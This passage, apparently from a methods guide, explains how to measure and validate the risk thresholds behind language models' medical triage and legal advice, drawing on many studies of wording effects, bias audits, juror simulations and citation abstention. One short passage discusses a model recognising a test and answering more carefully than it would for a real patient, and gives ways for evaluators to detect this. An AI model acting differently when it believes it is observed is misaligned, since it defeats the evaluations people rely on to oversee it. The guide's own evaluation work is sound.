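An estimated threshold can have a narrow confidence interval and still be wrong, because the interval doesn't account for badly written cases or a curve that doesn't describe how the model decides. The five checks below can expose these problems. A tester should run them in order, because a failure in one makes the later results hard to interpret.

### Recovering a planted preference

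The most direct way to test a measuring method is to fine-tune a model to follow a chosen preference, then measure that preference as if it were unknown.

A simulation is an easy first check. The tester generates answers from a known threshold and checks that the fitting software returns it. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, did this for a method that infers how much weight a decision-maker gives to each of four medical values. They simulated 500 decision-makers with known weights, and the method recovered the weights closely. They also used simulated decision-makers to choose one of the method's settings, so the match probably overstates the method's accuracy slightly. A simulation like this catches arithmetic mistakes, but it doesn't test the assumption that decisions follow the formula.

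Buchanan and Foster ran the fuller test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model chose between pairs of investments, each with an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in percent. They assumed that the model values an investment at

value = μ − r × (μ² + σ²)

where r is its aversion to risk. A model with r = 0 looks only at the return, and a model with a higher r gives up more return to avoid variation. Suppose one investment returns 8% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. The second has 4 points more return, but its μ² + σ² is 1,369 instead of 164. The two are equally good when r is 4/1,205, or 0.0033. Like a cost ratio, r is a rate of exchange between two things the model weighs.

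Buchanan and Foster tuned one copy of the model towards an r of 0.0001 and another towards 0.0045, then estimated r from pairs of investments they had left out of training.

| Planted r | Estimated r | Standard error | Difference from planted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 | −13% |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 | +1.3% |

The original model's estimate was 0.0091, so the method easily distinguished the three models. Buchanan and Foster write that both planted values lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the estimates are 4.3 and 3.5 standard errors away from those values, using the standard errors they report. These misses are small, and may be due to a slight bias in the estimates or to the tuning having planted slightly different values from the intended ones.

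Investment choices are a much easier test than medical advice. The prompt states the return and the risk, so the model doesn't have to estimate them, as it would if a patient described symptoms without giving a probability. The answer is a single letter whose score Buchanan and Foster could read directly, so nobody had to classify written answers. Training and testing used the same kind of question, and the training pushed the model's scores towards the same formula that the estimator fits.

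A tester could plant a medical threshold by fine-tuning a model on a few thousand cases with known probabilities, paired with advice that switches at 9%. A second model would get the same cases with advice that switches at 25%. The ladder should then use new wordings and some facts that weren't in the training cases. If it returns roughly 9% and 25%, the method works for this decision.

If the ladder gives both models the same threshold, or thresholds far from the ones they were trained on, the tester should check their advice on cases in the training format that were held out of training. If the advice changes at the trained threshold, the tuning worked, and the fault is in the ladder, the coding or the model's ability to apply the rule to new wordings. Otherwise the tuning failed, and the tester needs to repeat it before judging the method.

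The later checks are still needed after a model passes this one. Buchanan and Foster also recovered an r of about 0.0001 from a model trained with an earlier, simpler recipe. But adding a third, plainly worse investment changed how strongly that model preferred one of the original two.

### Relevant and irrelevant facts

The next check is whether the advice responds to facts that change the risk and ignores facts that don't. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, ran this check on ten open models. Each model read 352 records of children's emergency visits and assigned each one of five levels of urgency. The researchers then added one line to each record, such as the family's insurance status or the time of arrival, and compared the model's new answer with its original.

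They first ran every model five times on identical records. MedGemma-4B-PT gave the same answer all five times for only 3.7% of the records, so they dropped it because a change in its answer couldn't be attributed to the added line.

The most useful comparison is between Qwen2.5-7B and a version that the team had fine-tuned for triage. This table shows how often an added line changed the answer:

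| Added line | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Background details (average) | 16.0% | 5.3% |
| Having a seizure on arrival | 85.8% | 100% |
| Severe breathing difficulty with low oxygen | 86.1% | 92.6% |
| New confusion | 78.1% | 89.5% |
| Severe pain | 64.2% | 89.8% |
| Likely to need tests, fluids and medication | 37.2% | 44.6% |

A model that ignored everything added to the record would also score well on the first row, but the other rows rule out that explanation. After tuning, the model responded less to background details and more to symptoms. Medical training doesn't guarantee this result, since background details changed 41% of MedGemma-27B-IT's answers.

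Even a harmless line in a record can change an answer. Telling the fine-tuned model that the child's family spoke English changed 6.3% of its answers, and telling it that they needed an interpreter changed 5.4%. Testers should therefore compare two versions of the same line. A line about arriving during a busy night or weekend made the advice less urgent for 37 of the 352 children, and a line about arriving on a weekday did so for 23. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time if no child was in both groups, but almost never if all 23 were among the 37. The published totals don't show how many children were in both groups, so testers should keep the answer to every record.

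Some background details are relevant. The base model gave more urgent advice for a third of the children when there were concerns about safety at home, which may be sensible. Before looking at the answers, the tester should decide which details ought to matter.

The audit was lenient in two ways. The prompt listed most of the background details and told the models to disregard them, which few operators' prompts would do. Most of the symptoms were drastic, while a ladder relies on much weaker evidence, such as a long flight. Aljohani and colleagues repeated the audit on 245 handbook-style cases with similar results, but they had also tuned the model on 245 such cases. If these are the same cases, the repeat is weak evidence that the result generalises.

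When a relevant fact barely changes the advice, the tester should ask the model to state the probability with and without that fact. If the stated probability doesn't change either, the model isn't using the fact, and the step between those two cases on the ladder is meaningless. When an irrelevant detail changes the advice, asking the same question helps show whether the detail changed the model's estimate of the risk or its threshold.

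The tester can also express the effect of a detail as a shift in the threshold on the ladder. Assistant A, from the earlier example, recommends action half the time at a risk of 12%. A detail that raises this share to 60% has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 12% to about 10%.

### Predicting answers to new cases

Yamin and colleagues generally found 80% to 100% agreement in their triage study, but this only measures how well a threshold summarises the decisions it was fitted to. The same threshold could still predict new decisions poorly. Smolin and Wilder ran a harder test, predicting models' answers in settings and question formats that they had left out of the fit. They concluded that even weaker models' choices vary systematically with an underlying degree of belief, although the models may not represent that belief as a probability.

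For a ladder, the tester should hold back all the answers for some wordings and some patients, rather than a random sample of answers. If the fit uses 35 of the 40 answers to a vignette, predicting the other five is too easy to be a good test.

The woman who has recently flown but doesn't take the pill has a risk of 8.3%. At that risk, Assistant A's curve predicts "act" in 30% of answers, or 12 out of 40, and chance could easily produce anything from 7 to 18. If the assistant recommended action 26 times, the tester should suspect that it reacts too strongly to flights.

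To judge a threshold rule's accuracy, we need to know the best possible accuracy and the accuracy of always guessing the same answer. Assistant A's advice varies between runs, so even someone who knew exactly how often it gives each answer to each question could predict only 84% of its 360 ladder answers correctly. Always guessing "wait" would get 59% right. A threshold rule that predicts 82% of new answers correctly is therefore about as good as possible, while one that predicts 62% is hardly better than always guessing "wait".

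If the predictions fail, the tester can use the pattern of errors to decide what to do next. If the errors depend on one fact, the tester should build a second ladder with that fact at a different step. If they depend on the wording or the kind of patient, the model may have several thresholds. If the errors have no pattern and the rule predicts barely better than the floor, the tester should report that no threshold describes the model's advice.

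### Other wordings, formats and patients

Buchanan and Foster put the same investment choices to their models in three wordings. These are the estimates of r for three of the models:

| Model | Standard wording | Compact table | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.00015 | 0.0058 |

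Changing the wording hardly affects the estimate for Gemma, but for Llama the highest estimate is 60 times the lowest. The formula fitted Llama's answers equally well in the two wordings that produced those estimates, so a tester who used only one wording could not have detected the problem from the results.

The order of the options mattered most when the choice was close. Buchanan and Foster swapped the two investments and counted how often a model chose the same list position both times. Across seven open models, this never happened when one investment was better in every way, but it happened in 14% of ordinary trade-offs and in 42% of choices between investments of nearly equal value. A tester looking for an indifference point relies on these close choices, where order effects are strongest, so swapping the options is essential in any multiple-choice test.

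Answer format can shift the threshold without changing how the model interprets the case. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise* compared answers chosen from a lettered list with prose answers to the same 60 patient messages. Gemma 3 4B was right in 55% of lettered answers and 72% of prose answers, while Gemma 3 12B was right in 82% of lettered answers and 72% of prose answers. In 13 of the 14 cases that the smaller model got right only in prose, it picked "see a doctor in a few weeks" from the list but recommended care within 24–48 hours in prose.

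The researchers also trained simple classifiers to detect emergencies from the models' internal activity. While the models were reading the message, the classifiers did almost equally well in both formats, with AUROCs of 0.95 or more. At the start of the answer, the signal was weaker in two of the three models. This suggests that the format mainly affects how a model turns its reading of the case into an answer, although the classifiers can't show which information the model uses.

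When a prompt has to state the costs of the two errors, the tester should also vary how it describes them. In their training study, Yamin and colleagues wrote eight descriptions of a decision in which a false alarm costs 100 and a miss costs 500. The right threshold is 1/6 in all eight, so any difference between the results comes from the description.

Conversations need a separate run, with the patient's replies written in advance as described earlier. By the end, the patient should have given the same facts as in the single-message version. If the threshold differs, the tester should check whether the model gave its advice before it had all the facts, because then the two versions didn't present the same risk.

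For patient groups, the tester runs the ladder once per group and changes only the line that identifies the group. The tester should report separate thresholds if the difference between groups is larger than chance and wording can explain, and large enough to change advice that the operator cares about. Thresholds of 12% and 13% can usually be reported as one number. Thresholds of 12% for English speakers and 20% for patients who need an interpreter should be reported separately, because at a 15% risk the model would usually send an English speaker to hospital but advise a patient who needs an interpreter to stay at home.

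When a model has different thresholds for two groups of patients, reporting both doesn't show that the difference is justified. A higher threshold may be good advice for patients who live two hours from a hospital, but a higher threshold for patients who need an interpreter is a fault that should be fixed. If the threshold instead varies with how the question is worded, the tester should report the whole range, because nobody can know in advance which value a patient will get.

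### Responding to what the patient wants

Two patients with the same risk may reasonably want different advice, because one fears missing an emergency and the other fears hospitals. Before running this check, the operator has to decide whether the model should take these preferences into account. If the service applies one policy to everyone, the threshold should stay the same whatever the patient prefers.

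In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested how four models respond to patients' wishes. The cases came from 98,759 notes on patients insured through Medicaid, the US public programme for people with low incomes. Software picked out 69 notes that seemed to involve a choice and turned 22 of them into vignettes. The main experiment used two of these, one about a patient on chemotherapy who had no regular doctor and one about a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

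Each vignette ended either with no stated preference or with one of 12 statements, such as "I prefer the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller." The statements covered both ends of six scales, including tolerance for risk, concern about cost, and quality versus length of life. Each model answered every version once, for 104 trials, and rated from 1 to 5 how aggressive its own recommendation was.

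| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average shift, in points | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |

When given a patient's stated preference, the models reported in every usable answer that they had acknowledged the patient's values. Basu concludes that the recommendations themselves moved little, by 3% to 7% of the maximum. Those percentages seem to result from dividing by the four-point range twice. The shifts of 0.5 to 1.1 points are 13% to 27% of the maximum, which is still modest.

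The size of a shift also depends on where the model started. When the patient was willing to take risks, Claude and Gemini moved from 2 to 4, and DeepSeek moved from 3 to 4. DeepSeek's shift was smaller because it started closer to what the patient wanted, not because it responded less to the patient. A tester should therefore report where the advice ends up as well as how far it moved.

These results are a pilot because they come from only two vignettes, with one answer per version. The models produced the ratings themselves, and no clinician checked whether a "4" was more aggressive than a "3". Basu also used the chest-discomfort case to test six ways of making GPT-5.2 more responsive. None had a statistically significant effect, and asking the model to list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced the average shift.

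Chandak and colleagues inferred values from choices instead of asking for ratings. They wrote 50 dilemmas with two defensible recommendations each, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. Physicians reviewed labels showing whether each option promotes or violates autonomy (the patient's wishes), beneficence (the patient's interests), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times, and 25 US physicians answered once. They used logistic regression to find the weights on the four values that best explained each set of choices, much as the earlier fits found a cost ratio.

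The physicians often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 dilemmas neither option got more than 70% of their votes. Most models gave the same answer nearly every time. Autonomy received 44% of the weight in the physicians' pooled choices but only 6% to 13% in those of GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro. The exact weights are sensitive to how the options are labelled. When other physicians relabelled the options, the order of the four values stayed the same for only two of the 12 models, but the ranking of models by their distance from the physicians was much more stable.

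Chandak and colleagues also rewrote the sentences that expressed the values. Paraphrasing them changed fewer than 9% of three models' answers, compared with 3% when they reran the original text. Reversing the values changed 23%. The models clearly responded to the content, but the other 77% of answers are hard to interpret, because a model can give weight to a patient's wishes and still give the same answer if other considerations outweigh them. The researchers did not test whether a patient could get a model to adopt different weights.

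A ladder makes such results easier to interpret. The tester adds one sentence about the patient's wishes to all nine pulmonary embolism cases and measures the threshold again. These results are invented:

| Sentence added | Threshold | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 7.3 |
| "I'd rather go in for nothing than miss something." | 7% | 13.3 |
| "I only want to go in if I really need to." | 12.5% | 7 |

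This assistant becomes more cautious on request, but hardly less cautious. Some hospitals would want that. A hospital that wants the advice to adjust to the patient in both directions could convert the patient's answer into a cost ratio, state it in the prompt, and rerun the ladder to see whether the threshold changes to match.

### How many answers are enough

The number of answers depends on how precise the threshold has to be. If every wording gets the same number of runs, the uncertainty in the midpoint m is

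standard error² = (variance between wordings + variance from repeated answers to one wording) / number of wordings

A small pilot can estimate both variances. For assistant A, the variance between wordings was 0.16, and five runs of all nine cases in one wording add about 0.05. With eight wordings, the 95% interval for the threshold was about 9% to 16%. An interval of 10.2% to 14.1% would require 24 wordings, or 1,080 answers.

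Each check needs its own calculation. Estimating the threshold for one patient group takes as many answers as estimating it for all patients, so a tester with a fixed budget should choose the few groups where a difference would matter most.

### Written cases, real messages and recognised tests

Test cases are usually tidier than real ones. Aljohani and colleagues chose 352 of about 117,600 records because the notes were fairly complete, and a model may behave differently when a note contains only "chest pain, 2 days". Simplified tasks can also make a model look easier to steer than it is. Moon measured how far a stated threshold moved a model's probability of answering. The average effect was 0.18 in an abstract version of the task with no question, but 0.04 when the prompt contained a real trivia question and the model's own answer.

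The best remedy is to repeat the prediction check on a few hundred real, anonymised messages. The tester has a panel estimate the risk in each, then compares the model's advice with the ladder's predictions. Suppose the ladder predicts "act" for 30% of the messages with a risk near 8%, but the model recommends action for 45%. The model's threshold for real patients would then be nearer 9% than 12%. The panel's errors add uncertainty, so a small gap isn't a reason to discard the ladder.

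A model may recognise a test and answer more carefully than it would for a patient. Nine messages that list the same eight facts in the same order don't look like real messages. It helps to vary the order, leave in some spelling mistakes, and send the test cases through the same channel as real messages. The tester can also ask the model, in a separate session, whether each message came from a patient or a test, then compare the threshold for messages it labels as tests with the threshold for the others. This comparison isn't conclusive, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not have made that distinction when it answered, but a difference between the thresholds is still a reason to rely more on the real messages.

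Later models may have trained on published cases and the physicians' answers to them, so testers should keep at least one ladder private.

### When to measure again

A threshold applies only to one version of a model in one configuration. Chandak and colleagues describe their profiles as specific to the versions they tested. The operator should rerun the full ladder after any change to the model's weights, the system prompt, the tools or the amount of reasoning. If the base model changes, the operator should also repeat the planted-preference check, because the same tuning data may affect the new model differently.

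Some providers update a model without changing its name, so the operator also needs a short routine test. For assistant A, this could be cases 5, 6 and 7 in the same eight wordings, with five runs of each, for a total of 120 answers. If the new estimate is between about 9.6% and 15%, the difference from 12% could easily be due to chance. An estimate outside that range is a reason to run the full ladder. The short test can't detect a change in the advice for very low or very high risks, so the operator should still repeat the full ladder from time to time.

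## Applying the procedure to legal models

A tester can measure a legal model's threshold the same way as a medical model's, but the probability for each case is harder to establish. A scan can usually show whether a patient had a clot in the lung, but no such test exists for whether an email was privileged, because two competent judges may disagree and an appeal court may overrule them both. The tester therefore has to define the condition as something people can at least estimate, such as "a court would uphold the claim of privilege".

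Court records are a poor source of case probabilities because most disputes never reach a verdict. Prosecutors drop weak cases, and parties who expect the same result usually settle. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei et al., 2026) reports that Chinese courts have acquitted fewer than 0.1% of defendants in public prosecutions since 2010, largely because prosecutors had already screened the cases. An estimate based on those verdicts would wrongly suggest that nearly all suspects at the police station are guilty.

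The two errors can also harm different people. If an assistant needlessly tells a tenant to see a lawyer, the tenant pays the fee and the lawyer receives it. A wrongful conviction harms the defendant, while a wrongful acquittal mainly harms victims and the public. A report of a legal model's cost ratio should therefore state whose losses the ratio includes.

### Which legal decisions have a usable threshold

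Withholding a document as privileged is the easiest legal decision to measure, because the advice is yes or no and the same question comes up thousands of times. Telling a client to see a lawyer can also be measured if the question covers a single condition, such as "Will this tenant lose a valid defence unless she files an answer by Friday?" "Does this tenant need a lawyer?" is too broad because it covers many conditions.

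The threshold for rejecting a settlement depends on the offer. Suppose a client has a $100,000 claim, a trial would cost $10,000, and the other side offers $30,000. If p is the chance of winning, a trial is worth p × $100,000 − $10,000 on average, which is more than the offer when p is above 40%. An offer of $50,000 would raise that threshold to 60%. The tester can compare the calculated threshold with the model's indifference point. If the model recommends rejecting the $30,000 only when the chance of winning is above 55%, it is treating a certain $30,000 as equal to a trial worth $45,000 on average. A client who can't afford to lose might want that advice, but an insurer with thousands of claims probably wouldn't.

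A finding that a charge is proved also has a threshold, but the operator can't choose it because the law sets the standard of proof.

### Standards of proof as thresholds

Most US civil cases use the "preponderance of the evidence" standard, which means more likely than not. That is a threshold of 50% and a cost ratio of 1. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) explains that "clear and convincing evidence" requires substantially more confidence. Criminal courts require proof "beyond a reasonable doubt".

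The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting is the action, a needless action is convicting an innocent person and a missed case is acquitting a guilty one. If the first error is ten times as bad as the second, the cost ratio is 1/10 and the threshold is 10/11, or 91%. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2019), in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, note that other jurists preferred different ratios. Matthew Hale's five to one gives a threshold of 83%, and John Fortescue's twenty to one gives 95%.

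This calculation treats Blackstone's ten as the number of times worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one, but it could also be the number of guilty people acquitted for each innocent person convicted. Pi and colleagues cite a 1996 article by Michael DeKay on the difference. Suppose a court convicts everyone whose probability of guilt is above 10/11. If 900 defendants have a probability of 99% and 100 have a probability of 80%, the court convicts 9 innocent people and acquits 80 guilty ones, or about nine for each innocent person convicted. If all 1,000 have a probability of 99%, it convicts ten innocent people and acquits nobody. The threshold is the same in both cases, so we can't infer it from a count of a model's wrongful convictions and acquittals.

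Courts have refused to put a number on reasonable doubt. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) describes *McCullough v. State*, a 1983 case in which a Nevada judge told jurors that reasonable doubt was about seven and a half on a scale of zero to ten. The state's supreme court reversed the decision, calling the concept "inherently qualitative". A threshold of 75% would also have meant treating a wrongful conviction as only three times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Pi and colleagues report that laypeople and lawyers differ widely in how they understand "reasonable doubt". A tester can therefore report a model's threshold for conviction, but has no official number to compare it with.

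A deeper objection is that legal proof isn't a probability at all. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) gives the example of a self-employed businessman in a place where most self-employed businessmen cheat on their taxes. He probably cheats too, but no judge would convict him on that statistic alone. Other critics argue that judges and juries compare the prosecution's explanation of the evidence with the defence's and ask whether one is sufficiently more plausible, rather than calculating probabilities.

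Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, replies that the two accounts are compatible. If the comparisons are consistent, so that the order of the evidence doesn't matter and nobody counts the same evidence twice, relative plausibility behaves exactly like odds. But these odds compare only two particular explanations. The prosecution's explanation can be favoured by 10 to 1 over the defence's and still have a probability of only 50%, if the defence's has 5% and all others together have 45%. A tester should therefore ask a model how likely the defendant is to be guilty, not how much better the prosecution's explanation is than the defence's.

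Lazic's reply doesn't settle the tax example. The safest course is to build the ladder from evidence about the individual, such as spending that exceeds declared income, and to add a few cases in which group statistics give the same probability. A model that convicts in the first kind of case but not in the second has no single threshold, and many lawyers would say it is right to treat the two differently.

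The answer "there isn't enough evidence to say" also needs to be coded differently in law. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out that a court can't leave a case undecided, and that the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is insufficient. In a criminal case, the answer therefore counts as "not proved", whereas in medical triage it would be a deferral.

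Even when people agree on a threshold, a model may not be able to meet it. Pollanen examined tools that predict whether a defendant will commit a violent crime if released before trial. At typical cut-offs, they flag people who are later rearrested for violence about two to six times as often as people who aren't. If 3% of defendants are rearrested for violence, at most about 16% of those flagged will be. Detaining everyone flagged would then fall far short of a "more likely than not" standard. Recalibrating the scores wouldn't help because it doesn't improve how they rank defendants.

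### A worked example with privileged documents

In US litigation, each side has to hand over relevant documents, but confidential communications with lawyers about legal advice are generally privileged and so exempt. *An Empirical Study of the Application of Machine Learning and Keyword Terms* (Gronvall and Keeling, 2019) describes how companies and their lawyers review vast numbers of documents to find the privileged ones, often starting with keyword searches.

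Suppose a customer is suing a company over a late delivery. The company's law firm uses a model to sort emails into those a lawyer should check and those to hand over unchecked. A missed case is a privileged email that goes to the customer, and a needless action is a check on an email that isn't privileged. The figures in this example are invented.

Checking a flagged email takes three minutes and costs $15, whether or not the email is privileged. Handing over a privileged email costs $300 on average, because getting it back takes $150 of work and there is a 1% chance that its contents add $15,000 to the settlement. If p is the probability that an email is privileged, flagging it is cheaper when p × $300 is more than $15, which means when p is above 5%. A needless action costs $15, and a missed case costs $285, which is $300 minus the $15 saved by not checking. The firm's cost ratio is therefore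 285/15, or 19.

Every email in the ladder comes from the company's sales manager and contains the same damaging sentence, in which she admits she knew the delivery would be late. This keeps the harm of disclosure constant. Only the recipients, the subject line and the request change.

| Case | What changes from the case before | Case probability | Flagged, out of 40 | Cost ratio that puts the threshold here |
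|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (starting case: sent to one colleague, no lawyer) | 1% | 0 | 99 |
| 2 | An in-house lawyer is one of eight people copied in | 3% | 3 | 32.3 |
| 3 | The lawyer is one of only two people copied in | 5% | 7 | 19 |
| 4 | The subject line includes the word "privileged" | 8% | 15 | 11.5 |
| 5 | The email is addressed to the lawyer, with one colleague copied in | 15% | 29 | 5.7 |
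| 6 | It asks for the lawyer's thoughts | 30% | 37 | 2.3 |
| 7 | It asks what the contract says about delays | 60% | 40 | 0.7 |
| 8 | It asks for legal advice on how to answer the customer | 90% | 40 | 0.1 |

The firm can't calculate these probabilities by multiplying odds, as in the embolism ladder, because the legal test combines several conditions. A request for legal advice matters far more in an email to a lawyer than in one to the whole sales team. For each case, the firm instead takes 400 similar emails from past lawsuits and has senior lawyers who can see the whole file judge whether a court would uphold the privilege. It doesn't use labels from the original reviews, though they would be easier to use, because reviewers who withheld every doubtful email were applying their own threshold.

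Fitting the logistic curve described earlier gives an indifference point of 10% (95% interval 8.6% to 11.8%) and a cost ratio of 9 (7.5 to 10.6). The model chooses as if disclosing a privileged email cost $150, half of the firm's figure. Of 10,000 emails like case 4, the model would flag 3,750 and release 6,250, including 500 that are privileged. Checking the flagged emails and disclosing those 500 would cost $206,250, while checking all 10,000 would cost $150,000.

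Another run of the same ladder should change the subject line at an earlier step. *CNN Application in Detection of Privileged Documents in Legal Document Review* (2021) reports that law firms often search for words such as "privilege" and "counsel". A model trained on the results may give those words too much weight. A vendor's published recall, the share of privileged documents that its tool finds, can't replace the ladder because it depends on how many of the test documents were close calls.

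The 5% threshold is right only if a lawyer checks what the model flags. If the firm withheld flagged emails automatically, then among emails with a 5% risk, it would hide 19 that the customer was entitled to see for each privileged one it protected. Most of that harm would fall on the customer, and the firm's $15 doesn't include it.

### Models as jurors

Several studies have asked general-purpose models for verdicts. In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappala and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet an eight-page transcript of a mock sexual assault trial. The transcript's 24 versions varied the defendant's race and status, the number of accusers and the delay in reporting. Each model answered each version 32 times, for a total of 2,304 responses, each with a verdict and a probability of guilt.

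The models convicted in 21% of responses, compared with 49% for people in an earlier study that used the same transcripts, even though the models' average probability of guilt was higher (64% against 59%). Sun and colleagues conclude that the models had a higher threshold for conviction than people. That is plausible, but the spread of the estimates also matters. The models' estimates had a standard deviation of 12 points, while people's ranged from 22 to 32 points depending on the version. If the models' estimates were normally distributed and they convicted above a fixed threshold, that threshold would be about 74%. People using the same threshold would have convicted about 29% of the time, still more often than the models, because more of their estimates were very high. On this rough calculation, the models' higher threshold explains most of the gap in conviction rates.

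A single threshold for all three models would also be misleading. Claude's probability estimates barely varied (a standard deviation of 2.7 points around 62%), and it almost never convicted. Its threshold is probably above most of those estimates, but the data can't show how far above. In Sun and colleagues' regression table, Claude's odds of convicting are about one-fiftieth of o1's in cases reported after five years, although they write that verdicts didn't differ significantly between models.

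Applying the method for stated probabilities and decisions to the individual responses could give thresholds on the stated scale for GPT-4o and o1. The fit would need some caution because the models answered nine other questions before giving a verdict, including how credible the accuser was. The fit could also help explain the models' bias. White defendants had 1.58 times the odds of conviction, and the models also gave them higher probabilities of guilt, so at least part of the difference came from the estimates. Showing whether the threshold also differed would require a separate fit for each racial group.

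Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models*, collected 5,600 responses from GPT-4o about one robbery case. A masked robber fired into a shop floor, and two days later police took a gun of the same calibre from the defendant. The researchers varied how the firearms expert worded the conclusion and whether the defence cross-examined the expert. In half of the runs, they also used the prompt, not fine-tuning, to give the model material from a 2016 US government report that criticised firearm matching. Those prompts also called the model "an expert juror", so the government report may not explain the whole effect.

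The model convicted in 9.4% of all runs, but nearly all of its 525 guilty verdicts came from runs with neither the report nor a cross-examination. The published counts give the conviction rate in those runs:

| Expert's conclusion | Guilty, model without report or cross-examination | Guilty, people in the original study | Average stated probability, all model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive | 0% | 21% | 39.5% |
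| The gun "cannot be excluded" | 0.5% | 39% | 51.2% |
| "Complete agreement" of general features | 23.5% | 55% | 58.7% |
| A match, "more likely than not" | 38% | 60% | 61.4% |
| A match | 49% | 61% | 62.2% |
| A match to a "reasonable degree of ballistic certainty" | 73% | 55% | 61.5% |
| A match, in the US Justice Department's wording | 76% | 62% | 62.5% |

The model was less willing than people to convict on weak wording and more willing to convict on the strongest, which the overall figure of 9.4% doesn't show. The seven wordings work like a graded case set, but nobody has established the probability of guilt for each one, so a tester could instead fit a curve to the verdict and stated probability from each run. The published averages aren't enough for this because they combine runs with and without the report and the cross-examination.

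With the report in the prompt, the model convicted once in 2,800 runs, compared with 524 times without it. Its stated probabilities also fell for every wording, so the report changed the model's estimate of the evidence. We cannot tell whether the report also changed the threshold, because one guilty verdict is too few to fit a curve.

### Citing a case or declining to

In legal research, the model instead decides whether to cite an authority or admit that none of the available ones fits. Demir (2026) tested this in *Commit or Abstain?* with 5,314 excerpts from US court opinions. Each excerpt cites an earlier case, and the model has to choose which of five statements gives that case's holding (what the court decided). Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case in 1,670 items and added the option "none of these". Declining counts as the action, so a missed case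 is a wrong citation and a needless action is declining when the correct holding was available.

Six generative models cited a holding in 38% to 86% of the items where none was correct, but declined in only 2% to 8% of the items that had a correct one. These rates show a strong tendency to answer rather than decline, but we can't infer a threshold from them because each model has only one operating point and gave no probabilities. Demir also tested four decision models, including Jev, which You and colleagues had tried on triage. Jev was the most cautious. It cited a wrong holding in 30% of the items without a correct one, but needlessly declined in 26% of the others. Decision models return probabilities, so a user can set the threshold directly.

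Demir also tried accepting an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only when a decision model agreed with it. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of items, while needless human reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The extra check is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a needless review, because needless reviews rose by 9.7 percentage points and wrong citations fell by 9.0. Most lawyers would put the ratio far higher, but Demir knows of no empirical estimate and used ratios of 1, 5 and 10 as illustrations. At a ratio of 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the items to a person.

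### Measurements on fine-tuned legal models

The same study comes closest to comparing a legal model with its base model. Demir fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on 10,000 items, once using the correct answers and once using Jev's probabilities.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Cited a holding when none was correct | Declined when one was correct | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 21.8% | 58.1% | 0.658 |
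| Tuned on Jev's probabilities | 31.2% | 24.6% | 0.777 |
| Tuned on correct answers | 38.1% | 7.2% | 0.889 |

Training on correct answers raised accuracy from 43.6% to 74.9% but made the model more likely to cite a holding. The tuned model made about 190 more wrong citations than the original, including those where the correct holding was available, and about 1,850 fewer needless refusals. A firm that considers a wrong citation more than ten times as bad as a needless refusal would be worse off with the tuned model, despite its higher accuracy. The firm could probably do better than with the original model by keeping the tuned one, which is much better at telling whether a holding fits, and making it decline at a lower probability that none does.

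Calibration also improved greatly, so these rates don't show how much of the shift came from the threshold. Demir has published every model's outputs, which might let someone separate the two effects. But each version comes from a single training run, and there was no placebo fine-tune.

Most other evidence comes from models that predict criminal judgments. *Beyond Guilt* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that Chinese legal models such as DISC-Law assigned a charge to every case, even when the defendant had acted in self-defence. Public collections of Chinese judgments contained only guilty verdicts, so the models had not been trained on any acquittals. If such a model has a threshold, it is below the probability of guilt in every case tested. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to rewrite half of the cases so that the defendant was innocent, then fine-tuned a model on the result.

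Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tested that fine-tuned model on other cases:

| Test cases | Innocent defendants found guilty | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten cases from the same source as the training data | 9.3% | 27.1% |
| Rewritten cases from another source | 47.6% | 2.4% |
| Real judgments from South Korean courts | 82.9% | 50.1% |

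The model convicted more readily in the second row than in the first, as it would have if its threshold had fallen. In the last row, it convicted 83% of innocent defendants but only 50% of guilty ones, so a different threshold couldn't have corrected its verdicts. Jeong and Lee suggest that it had learned artificial signs of innocence from the rewritten cases. Moving from Chinese cases to Korean ones may also have contributed.

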